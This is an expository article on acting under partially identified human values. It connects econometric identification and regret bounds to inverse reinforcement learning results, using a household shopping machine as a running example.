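# Acting Safely When Human Values Are Only Partially Identified

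## What data can and cannot settle about values

Human values are partially identified when the evidence about what people want fits more than one account of their values, and would still do so however much of it were collected. The term comes from econometrics, the branch of economics that studies how to draw conclusions from data. It matters for artificial agents because an agent acting on someone's behalf has to rely on this sort of evidence, such as the person's past behavior, their choices between pairs of options, or an objective that somebody wrote down. One response is to pick the account that fits best and act as if it were true. Econometricians who work on partial identification instead keep every account that fits and ask what a decision maker can still do well.

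### A machine that does the shopping

Suppose a household machine watches a person buy milk for a year and must then take over the errand. At the corner shop, oat milk costs $3.50 a carton and dairy milk costs $3.80, and the person buys oat milk every week.

The usual formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. States describe how things stand at a given moment, such as how much milk is in the fridge, which shop the buyer is in, and what the prices are. Actions are the available choices, such as buying one carton, the other, or neither. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, such as the chance of an empty fridge on Thursday if nobody buys milk on Monday. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action to represent what the person values. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each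 situation, such as "When the fridge is nearly empty, buy the cheapest carton."

When the reward function is known, finding the best policy is a computational problem. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction and infers a reward function that would explain observed behavior. This requires an assumption about how people turn values into behavior. The simplest is that they choose whatever the reward function scores highest.

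At least two reward functions explain the year of oat milk purchases. In one, the person only wants to save money, so the reward of a carton is minus its price. In the other, the person also has an allergy, so a carton of dairy milk has a further penalty equivalent to losing $5. Oat milk has the higher reward at the corner shop under both. Suppose the shop closes and the machine goes to a supermarket where oat milk costs $4.00 and dairy milk $3.20. If the person only wants to save money, buying oat milk wastes 80 cents, but if they are allergic, buying dairy milk leaves them $4.20 worse off.

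Those two figures are regrets. Regret is how much worse a choice does than the best available choice, judged by a given reward function. In the notation of the econometrician Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, the regret of action *c* is

max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*),

where *w* is welfare, *d* ranges over all the available actions and *s* is the "state of nature", one way the unknown facts might be. (This is a different use of "state" from the one in an MDP.) For a machine that is unsure what someone values, each candidate reward function is one such *s*.

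### More data, and different data

Suppose the person at the corner shop is absent-minded and takes the wrong carton about one week in twenty, whatever is at stake. A second year of receipts would improve the machine's estimate of that rate. Ten weeks of receipts give a poor estimate and a thousand weeks give a good one, because sampling error, the gap between the estimate and the true rate, shrinks as receipts accumulate. Telling thrift from allergy is an identification problem, which more receipts would not solve even if the machine had the exact rate, because both explanations predict the same receipts.

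The distinction goes back to Koopmans's *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949). Koopmans proposed to set sampling aside by imagining that the investigator already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation". No amount of the same data can reveal what is still unknown at that limit.

Koopmans's example is a market in which economists observe the price and quantity of a good in each period. Each observation is the point where a demand line crosses a supply line, and unseen disturbances shift both lines. Suppose a one-dollar rise in price cuts demand by two units and raises supply by two. A prankster who knows the true equations adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the mixture as the demand equation. In it, a one-dollar rise cuts demand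 by two thirds of a unit. The prankster then presents a second mixture, two fifths demand and three fifths supply, as the supply equation. In that one, a one-dollar rise increases supply by two fifths of a unit. Every observation that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the false pair, and the false demand line still slopes down and the false supply line still slopes up. No statistical analysis of any number of observations can tell the two pairs apart.

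Economists can recover part of the model by observing a variable that affects only one side of the market. Suppose the good is a crop, and rainfall affects supply but does not directly affect demand. Any mixture of the supply and demand equations would then include rainfall, so it could not be mistaken for the demand equation, which does not. Rainfall records therefore let the economist recover the true demand line, but recovering the supply line requires another variable that moves demand alone. Koopmans adds that the inference holds only if the model is right, and that it fails if rain turns out to have no effect on supply. In another example, the data identify only part of the demand equation. It includes this year's and last year's income, and nothing moves supply alone, so the data determine the relative importance of the two incomes but not the response to price.

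Behavior, like the market, has two unseen sources, what a person wants and how they go about getting it. In both cases, Manski's general rule applies that an identification problem can be solved only with stronger assumptions or a new process that generates different data. The machine would learn more from a single trip to the supermarket with the person than from another decade of corner-shop receipts.

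### The identified set

A quantity is point-identified when unlimited data, together with the assumptions one accepts, leave a single possible value. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recounts that for most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as all or nothing. If the data did not yield a single value, they added assumptions until they got one. A quantity is partially identified when data and assumptions rule out some logically possible values but leave more than one. The survey chapter *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the remaining values, called the identified set, as all those that satisfy the assumptions and could generate the distribution of observations in the data.

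In the milk example, we can write down the identified set. Let the reward of a carton be minus its price, with an extra penalty of *k* dollars for dairy milk. We don't know *k*, and it may be negative for someone who likes dairy. Apart from slips, the person buys oat milk at the corner shop, so its price of 3.50 must be less than dairy's 3.80 + *k*. This implies only that *k* is above −0.30. The identified set includes the thrifty person (*k* = 0), the allergic one (*k* = 5) and someone with a mild taste for dairy. The right purchase at the supermarket depends on whether *k* is above 0.80, which the receipts don't determine.

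Missing answers to a survey show the same thing with a set that has two ends. Suppose a manufacturer asks a random sample of owners whether the machine should throw out spoiled food without asking first. Of those it approaches, 80% answer, and 60% of those who answer say yes. What share of all owners would say yes? The yes-sayers who answered make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the whole. The other 20% of owners stayed silent. If all of them would have said no, the true share is 48%, and if all would have said yes, it is 68%. In symbols, if *r* is the share of owners who answer, *a* the share of yes among them and *u* the share of yes among the silent,

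true share = *r* · *a* + (1 − *r*) · *u*.

The survey measures *r* and *a* but not *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the width of the interval equals the share of people who do not answer. Interviewing ten times as many people would leave the interval at 48% to 68%, because the same share would not answer.

### What an assumption buys

To get a narrower interval from the same survey, one has to assume something about the silent fifth.

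| Assumption about those who did not answer | True share of yes |
|---|---|
| None | 48% to 68% |
| They are no keener on the idea than those who answered | 48% to 60% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them would say yes | 54% to 62% |
| Their share of yes is within ten points of the respondents' share | 58% to 62% |
| They are just like those who answered | 60% |

The assumption in the last row is common practice, usually applied within groups of similar age or schooling. It gives a single number, but the survey cannot refute it because it contains no data on what people who did not respond think. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less believable the conclusion. The law is more a warning than a theorem. It ranks assumptions only where one implies another,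 as the last row of the table implies the one above it, and it does not specify how much credibility is lost with each stronger assumption.

Missing answers can add a lot of uncertainty in practice. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) reanalyzes a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded, a rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. That margin covers sampling error only. Dominitz and Manski replaced it with a total margin that also includes bias from missing answers, calculated as the square root of the largest mean squared error possible under the stated assumptions. (On this scale, sampling error alone would contribute about 1.3 points.)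 With no assumption about the people who did not respond, the estimate is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points, and polling any number of additional people at the same response rate would not improve it. If between 30% and 70% of the nonrespondents favored Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If support for Trump among them was between zero and ten points lower than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points, which puts it below 50% without any new data.

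Reward learning faces the same trade-off. If the person's slips at the corner shop are equally likely whatever the stakes, their frequency has nothing to do with *k*. If we instead assume that slips become rarer as the stakes rise, according to a known formula, the slip rate determines *k* exactly. The receipts are the same in both cases, so all the extra precision comes from the formula and is only as reliable as the formula.

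Better data can narrow the interval with weaker assumptions. In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) draw a random subsample of the people who failed to respond and try hard to reach them. Suppose the manufacturer does this with its silent owners, reaches three quarters of the subsample, and finds that half of those say yes. The share among all the silent owners then lies between 37.5% and 62.5%, and the share among all owners between 55.5% and 60.5%. This narrows the interval from twenty points to five without assuming that silent owners resemble those who responded. The method still assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given the first time, and Coppock and colleagues warn that a change of interview method or a cash incentive can violate this assumption.

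Combining several sources of evidence can also narrow a set. Manski describes three clinicians whose records separately place the survival rate for a treatment between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients have the same underlying chance of survival, the rate must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest interval, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this result. If the three intervals had no values in common, the assumption of a common survival rate would be false. Evidence can therefore sometimes refute an assumption that links different sources, whereas the manufacturer's first survey could not refute any assumption about the owners who did not answer.

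### Keeping every hypothesis that fits

A common response is to apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For the corner-shop receipts, that would be thrift, which needs one term where the allergy needs two. Manski rejects this approach because "simplicity" has no agreed meaning outside special settings such as the computational complexity of algorithms. He also knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses, however defined, are more likely to be true, and he notes that the advice was never designed for decisions. Milton Friedman, who recommended simplicity as a criterion in 1953, conceded that the choice among equally well-fitting hypotheses must "to some extent be arbitrary". Manski objects that Friedman never explained why a scientist has to choose one at all.

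The razor has serious defenders. Manski cites a 2025 argument by Sterkenburg, from statistical learning theory, that justifies a preference for simplicity as a means to an end, without assuming that the truth is simple. But guarantees in that theory typically cover only new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones, where thrift and allergy predict equally well. The supermarket is a different source, and there their predictions differ. (There is also a proof that simplicity does not pick out the right answer for human values, which belongs with the subject of human error.) Manski's own criterion, credibility, is no more precise. Manski admits that it is a subjective notion which may defy deep definition, so a critic could say that one vague word has replaced another. Still, someone who runs out of credible assumptions is left with a larger set of hypotheses, while someone who follows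 the razor always ends up with one.

Manski's alternative is to use the whole set when making the decision. In the survey of owners, suppose the manufacturer will switch on automatic disposal if most owners want it. An interval of 48% to 68% does not settle the matter, but an interval of 54% to 62% does, even though the exact share is still unknown. If the same action is best throughout the set, the decision maker does not need to narrow it further. Otherwise, the decision maker faces what Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls ambiguity, a term borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg, and needs some further rule. Manski favors minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest regret over the set is smallest.

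### Bounds too wide to use

A long-standing objection to reporting every possibility consistent with the data is that the range is often too wide to be useful. In 1954, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers, but Cochran later played the idea down because, according to Manski, the resulting errors looked too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar point about worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect, which often include zero and so leave open whether the treatment helps or harms.

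Suppose half of a group of households run their machine in a mode that asks before acting, and 70% of them are satisfied. The other half run it in a mode that just acts, and 50% are satisfied. Nobody observes how a household would have felt in the other mode, so each mode's outcomes are missing for half the group. If everyone used the asking mode, satisfaction would be somewhere between 35% and 85%. For the acting mode, the range is 25% to 75%. The advantage of asking is therefore between −40 and +60 points. With a yes-or-no outcome and two options, the interval for the difference is always 100 points wide and always contains zero, so records of this kind can never show which mode is better without assumptions. If the manufacturer had assigned the modes by lottery, and every household had complied and reported back, the missing outcomes would be missing at random, and the 20-point gap would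 be a fair estimate of the effect.

Manski replies that the width reflects the evidence, and that a researcher who dislikes it should look for better data or defensible assumptions. This is a reasonable standard for reporting research. An agent has a harder problem because it has to act, and even doing nothing has consequences. If its set is so wide that every available action is terrible under some member, advice to respect the whole set gives it little guidance, and Cochran's complaint still applies.

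Even a very wide identified set can leave a good choice. The set for the milk buyer has no upper limit, but buying oat milk at the supermarket has a regret below $1.10 for every value of *k* in the set, while the regret of buying dairy milk grows without bound as *k* rises. The machine can buy oat milk and be nearly or exactly right without knowing whether it works for a miser or for someone with an allergy. An agent that acts well under every reward function in the identified set may not need to know which one is true.

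## Which reward functions fit the evidence, and which differences matter

The milk buyer's choices each took one step, and the receipts left only one number undetermined. Most human activity takes many steps, so someone may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone. Suppose for now that the observer knows exactly how the person turns rewards into behavior, including how often they make mistakes. Unknown biases make the problem harder and need separate treatment. Even with this knowledge, the identified set can be large, and its shape depends on the kind of evidence.

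Some notation helps. The return of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. Write V(s) for the expected return of someone who acts as well as possible from state s, and

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

for the expected return of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Here s′ is the next state, and E is an average over the states to which a might lead.

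### An optimal demonstrator

If the person never errs, the identified set contains every reward function under which Q(s,a) is highest for the action they take, in every state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out this set. For rewards that depend only on the state, it comes down to a list of linear inequalities, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives in this form:

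(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R lists the reward of each state, P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the action the person takes, Pₐ is the same table for an alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value V(s) of each state when the person acts as they do. Multiplying this list by P₁ gives the average value of the next state after the chosen action, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the average after the alternative. So the inequality requires the chosen action to lead to states that are, on average, at least as good as those the alternative leads to.

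This is a weak requirement. If two reward functions satisfy it, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, because then every action is as good as any other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, remove that trivial answer by assuming that the person sometimes takes each of the best actions, so that an action they never take must be worse. The set then contains every r for which some function Ψ satisfies

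r(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly for the actions the person takes.

Ψ serves as the value function. The formula doesn't limit how far a rejected action falls short, so *k* had no upper limit for the milk buyer.

### A noisily rational demonstrator

Slips are informative if the observer knows how they arise. In the usual model, called Boltzmann-rational after a formula from physics, a person takes better actions more often, and the odds depend on how much better they are:

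π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ).

π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ sets the amount of noise. In the version that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyze, the person also gets a small bonus for being unpredictable, which V and Q include. Either way, λ times the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their Q values.

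The buyer who picks up the wrong carton one week in twenty has odds of 19 to 1 of picking the right one, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94. If λ is one dollar, oat milk must be better by $2.94 at the corner shop, so *k* is 2.64 and the machine should buy oat milk at the supermarket. If λ is 25 cents, *k* is about 0.44 and the machine should buy dairy.

With many steps, even a known λ is not enough, because Q mixes the immediate reward with the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward function fits the observed behavior exactly when it has the form

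r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

for some function v, and any v at all will do. Each choice of v is a different guess about how good the states are, and the formula then gives the immediate rewards that would explain the behavior under that guess. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. In a task with ten states and four actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state sum to one, so behavior supplies only 30 independent numbers, and ten stay free, one for each state.

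It follows that if r fits, so does

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

for any function h. Changing a reward in this way is called potential shaping. It works like a deposit: the person receives h on arriving in a state and pays it back on leaving. The discounting makes the payment and the repayment cancel, so over the whole course of events only −h(start) is left, and no action can alter that. (In a task that ends, h is zero at the end.) In terms of Q, every action available in state s loses the same amount h(s). The differences between actions stay as they were, and so do the choice probabilities.

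### Comparisons between trajectories

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Instead of watching someone act, a researcher can show them two trajectories and ask which is better. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two and β is the precision of the person's judgment, the standard model is

probability of preferring the second = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

The identified set contains every reward function for which β(G₂ − G₁) equals the logarithm of the observed odds for each pair shown.

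How far the evidence narrows down the reward function depends on what the researcher may show people. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between fragments of any length determine the reward of every transition that can occur, because the researcher may compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. But I would not expect people to answer such questions well.

 It is hard to rate the pressing of a button while ignoring what the button does next.

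Comparisons between complete trajectories from a starting state are more natural, but they cannot rule out reward functions that differ from the true one only by potential shaping, as long as h is the same at every possible start. They also don't determine the reward of anything that cannot be reached.

A person who never errs when comparing outcomes tells the researcher less than one who does, because perfect answers reveal only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough to determine which gambles are better. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 for certain, and another gives 3 or 0 with equal chance. The gamble averages 1.5, so it is the better choice. A reward function that assigns 1.5 to the top outcome instead of 3 ranks the three outcomes the same way, but the gamble then averages 0.75 and the certain option is better. Asking people to compare gambles directly would provide the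 missing information.

Several pieces of evidence about the same reward function leave only the candidates consistent with all of them, as with the three clinicians' records. Skalse and colleagues show that two sources together always narrow the candidates further than either alone if each rules out something the other allows. Unfortunately, they also observe that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

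### When a harmless ambiguity turns harmful

Many reward functions can fit the evidence without causing a problem for the agent. Skalse and colleagues propose that evidence is sufficient for a given use if any two reward functions it does not distinguish give the same result in that use. Optimal demonstrations, noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons are all sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment the evidence came from. Perfect comparisons can be insufficient, for the reason the gamble illustrates.

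A small example shows what happens when the environment changes. A person at a starting state chooses between two actions. Action a earns 1 and leads to state X, while b earns 0 and leads to state Y. The episode ends in either state with no further reward, and γ is 1. With λ = 1, the person chooses a about 73% of the time.

Now let h(Y) = 5 and let h be zero elsewhere. The shaped reward assigns 5 to b and −5 to Y. The totals are still 0 for b and 1 for a, so this reward predicts the same 73%, and an agent that adopts it still chooses a. Now suppose the environment changes so that b leads to X instead of Y. The −5 at Y no longer offsets the 5 for b, so the agent scores b at 5 and a at 1 and chooses b, although a is still better by 1.

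The agent's mistake was to credit the 5 to the action. If it had recorded the 5 as a reward for arriving in Y, it would not have counted that reward once b stopped leading there, and a would have remained the best action. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, provided the shaping reward depends on the state actually reached. But the agent cannot tell from behavior in the old environment which record is right, because b always led to Y there.

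Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version for rewards that may depend on the state reached. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly can take any average value in the new one. Suppose an action succeeds or fails with equal chance, and the true reward is 2 for success and 0 for failure. A reward of −8 for success and 10 for failure has the same average, 1, and so predicts the same behavior. If the chance of success rises to 60%, the true average becomes 1.2 and the other becomes −0.8. Other pairs of rewards that average 1 at equal odds could give any average at 60%. The theorem no longer holds if rewards depend only on state and action, but the two-action example still goes wrong.

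### Watching people in more than one environment

The same example suggests a remedy, which is to watch the person after the rebuilding as well. The person still chooses a 73% of the time, whereas the reward with h(Y) = 5 predicts about 2%, so the observer can rule that reward out.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify the reward function up to an added constant, provided the person has the same rewards in both and the environments differ sufficiently in their transition probabilities or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the requirement simply: identification fails if shaping the true reward one way for the first environment and another way for the second can give the same function. Such a match must satisfy one equation for every pair of state and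 action with only two unknowns per state, so identification usually succeeds when actions have varied effects.

It does not hold for the two versions of the example. They require h(X) and h(Y) to be equal, but both could be 5. Then a appears to earn 6, b appears to earn 5, and X and Y each subtract 5, which fits the behavior in both versions. If a third version let b end the episode immediately, an agent with this reward would score b at 5 and a at 1, and again choose wrongly.

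Even where the condition holds, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities cause large errors in the reward when the environments are nearly alike. The leftover constant is also harmless only if actions cannot change how long the task lasts, since an extra point per step gives an agent a reason to prolong the task. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and to people who share one environment but discount future rewards at different rates.

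Data from a single environment can sometimes be enough to identify the reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with a fixed number of steps and deterministic transitions. A deadline helps because behavior changes as it approaches, and on the last step only the immediate reward counts. If a person can get from any state-action pair to any other, and the task has enough steps, the data identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the lengths of all possible loops have no common factor above one.

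An example with two rooms shows why loops matter. If a person must alternate between the rooms, adding 1 to the reward for every action in the first and subtracting 1 for every action in the second changes the total reward by the same amount for all trajectories with the same start and length. The person's behavior therefore stays the same. If the person can also stay in a room, their choices determine how many steps they spend in each, so the change in total reward can differ between trajectories. For this reason, Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which it can stand still.

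This can fail when transitions are random. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, someone who values one state ten points more than the rest behaves just like someone who is indifferent. People reveal preferences about the future only as far as they can influence it. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random transitions, provided that in each state the person has at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

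### People who discount differently

So far the agent has used the same discount factor as the person. Choices alone do not reveal that factor, a point that *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces to work by the economist John Rust in 1994. Even if the factor is known, there is a problem if the agent should use a different one.

Behavioral research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* now measures impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit that follows has a reward of 30. With *k* = 1, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the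 benefit is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. A resolute person buys and exercises anyway, a naive one buys and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees this and never buys. An observer therefore has to know which kind of person they are watching before they can infer rewards from these choices.

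Suppose they do know. Skalse and Abate prove that the evidence can still be too ambiguous to find the right policy for an agent that discounts differently. In the two-action example, let the person discount hyperbolically with *k* = 1, so that the second step counts half. A reward function that assigns −2.5 to b and 5 to Y gives b a total of −2.5 + 5/2 = 0, the same as under the true reward function. An assistant that does not discount would score b at 2.5 and a at 1, and would choose b, even though the environment has not changed.

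The theorem covers nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, whenever the person and the agent differ in how much weight they give the next step relative to the present one. It shows that a misleading reward function always exists, but not that a learning algorithm would pick it or how much an agent would lose by following it. The problem affects an assistant meant to help the person keep going to the gym, but not one meant to reproduce the person's own choices, including their impatience.

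### Predictions that do not need the reward

Economists met these problems earlier in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people and firms that repeatedly choose among a few options while considering the future. Their models leave one payoff per state undetermined, as in the count above. But economists often want to predict the response to a particular policy, which may not require knowing the payoffs. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when all the payoff functions that fit the data predict the same response.

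Adding a known amount to a payoff is the clearest case. If two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, they still differ only by that shaping after the same bonus is added to both, so they predict the same behavior. Multiplying a payoff is another matter, because it multiplies part of the shaping too. In the two-action example, with h(Y) = 5, the totals are:

| Change to the environment | True totals for a and b | Totals under the shaped reward |
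|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Bonus of 2 for taking b | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Reward for taking b doubles | 1 and 0 | 1 and 5 |
| b leads to X | 1 and 0 | 1 and 5 |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also find that removing an option generally leaves the prediction of behavior identified, while giving one group the payoffs of another generally does not. Predicting welfare requires further conditions beyond those needed to predict behavior.

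A change in milk prices adds a known amount to the payoffs. If a buyer is noisily rational with a known λ, their corner-shop receipts are therefore enough to predict what they would buy at the supermarket. If the buyer never makes mistakes, the receipts give only an inequality between payoffs, which isn't enough to predict their choice.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied American landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops and who face costs when they switch. An earlier model had set some of those costs to zero because better information was lacking. The researchers then used land resale prices to estimate a second model without that restriction, and the data rejected the restriction. Even so, both models predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns. But they predicted opposite responses to a higher replanting cost, which is similar to a fertilizer tax.

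When the data do not identify a prediction, one can still compute its range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) find the smallest and largest outcome over all payoff functions that fit the data and satisfy some mild restrictions, such as positive costs. They revisit a 2007 comparison of export subsidies that ranked subsidies on export revenue first and subsidies on the cost of entering the export market last. The ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if the money a firm recovers on leaving the market does not vary with the firm's circumstances. Without that assumption, entry subsidies might rank first.

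### What an agent can safely ignore

An agent can do the same calculation for its own decision. It finds the range of the difference in value between two actions over the identified set, using the environment where it will act and the discounting it will use. If one action is at least as good as every alternative under every reward function in the set, the agent can pick any of those functions and plan as if it were true. This covers potential shaping in an unchanged environment and known additions to the rewards of a noisily rational person. In these cases the agent doesn't need a robust method, and caution would only reduce its performance.

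After the transitions or discounting change, or some rewards are rescaled, the range of one action's possible advantage over another often includes zero. In the rebuilt two-action example, the advantage of a over b is 1 + h(X) − h(Y), which can be any number. Either action's regret can then be arbitrarily large, depending on which reward function in the set is correct, and the evidence alone gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over the other.

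We can bound the regret with the mild assumption that no single step is worth more than 2 or less than −2. The advantage of a over b must then lie between −3 and 4, so choosing a risks a regret of at most 3 and choosing b a regret of at most 4. The set still does not determine which action is better, but an agent can now compare these bounds. Larger problems of this kind need methods that plan against the whole set, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) studies.

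## When human error is unknown: sets that are too wide or miss the truth

An observer who knows exactly how a person turns rewards into behavior can narrow the identified set by watching that person in new surroundings. But nobody knows this about real people, who procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks. When a person's choice is suboptimal under a reward function, the function may be wrong or the person may have made a mistake.

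Suppose the machine now follows the milk buyer to the supermarket, where dairy milk is cheaper, and the person buys oat milk there too. If the person never errs, *k* must be above 0.80. But a thrifty person might have picked up the usual carton out of habit, so if the machine allows for that possibility, it can no longer use this trip to distinguish thrift from allergy.

### Any values fit any behavior

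*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner. The planner is the process that turns a reward function into behavior, and it includes the person's biases and errors. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To avoid the problem of estimating π from limited samples, the paper assumes that the observer knows π and so can predict what the person would do in every situation.

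Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every reward function and every policy π, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, the identified set therefore contains every reward function. Watching the person in more environments cannot help, because π already specifies what the person does in every situation. They regard this as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, since what people do implies nothing about what they value without a further assumption.

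Armstrong and Mindermann test whether Occam's razor can rule out planner-reward pairs that look contrived, such as one whose planner ignores its reward function. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit the behavior perfectly but give an agent no useful information about what the person wants.

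| Planner | Reward function | What an agent maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything at all, since every outcome scores the same |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what the person does, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person does |

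All three pairs in the table are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Given any pair that fits, a short program can compute π by running the planner on the reward function, so π is hardly more complex than the simplest fitting pair. Given π, a few more lines of code produce each pair in the table.

A second result is that the true pair (p, R), whatever it is, has a reversed pair (−p, −R) that predicts the same behavior. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice, so the result is p(R), which is π. If the milk buyer wants to save money and usually succeeds, the reversed pair describes someone who wants to waste money and usually fails. The second description adds little more than two minus signs to the first, and both predict the same receipts.

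These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as finding a maximum or changing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language that represents the true pair with a single character, but only if they already knew that pair. Occam's razor also fails with other measures of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if the measure includes running time. Limiting only the reward function's complexity leaves the first degenerate pair, and limiting only the planner's leaves the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but using the first pair in some states and the second in the rest can still meet this requirement.

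Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their argument is qualitative. A reasonable pair must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the pair would have to include the size of that effect for each person and each kind of good. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments, so behavior alone doesn't determine many details of the pair.

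This doesn't show that a simpler description exists. Human behavior comes from a large and messy brain, and a long account of goals and biases could still be the shortest program that reproduces it. A similar argument would count against physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. The conjecture may be false, but the result about the reversed pair does not depend on it. Even if the true pair were the simplest, its reverse would be nearly as simple. A prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit might strongly favor one of the two, but which one could depend on whether maximizing or minimizing takes less code in the chosen programming language, rather than on anything about the person.

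### Half of the worst regret

An agent that cannot find the right reward function also cannot do tolerably well under every function in this set, as a short proof shows.

Write V_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under R. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the return, so V_−R(π) = −V_R(π). Of all reward functions and policies, let R and π′ be the combination with the largest possible regret, and call that regret D. If π* is the best policy under R, then D = V_R(π*) − V_R(π′). Now take any policy π:

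- Its regret under R is V_R(π*) − V_R(π).
- Its regret under −R is at least V_R(π) − V_R(π′), because the agent could have followed π′ instead.

Adding the two lines cancels V_R(π) and leaves D. The two regrets therefore cannot both be below D/2, so under R or under −R the agent's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between a and b, and R gives 1 for a and 0 for b. Always choosing a has a regret of 1 under −R, and always choosing b has a regret of 1 under R. A coin toss has an expected regret of one half under both, and no policy can guarantee less. The bound still holds if the agent has the option of doing nothing, since doing nothing is also a policy. A guarantee of D/2 is of little use when D is the difference between a good outcome and a disaster.

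The proof uses only R and −R, so a set with just these two members is enough to defeat the agent. Any set that puts no limits on the planner contains both.

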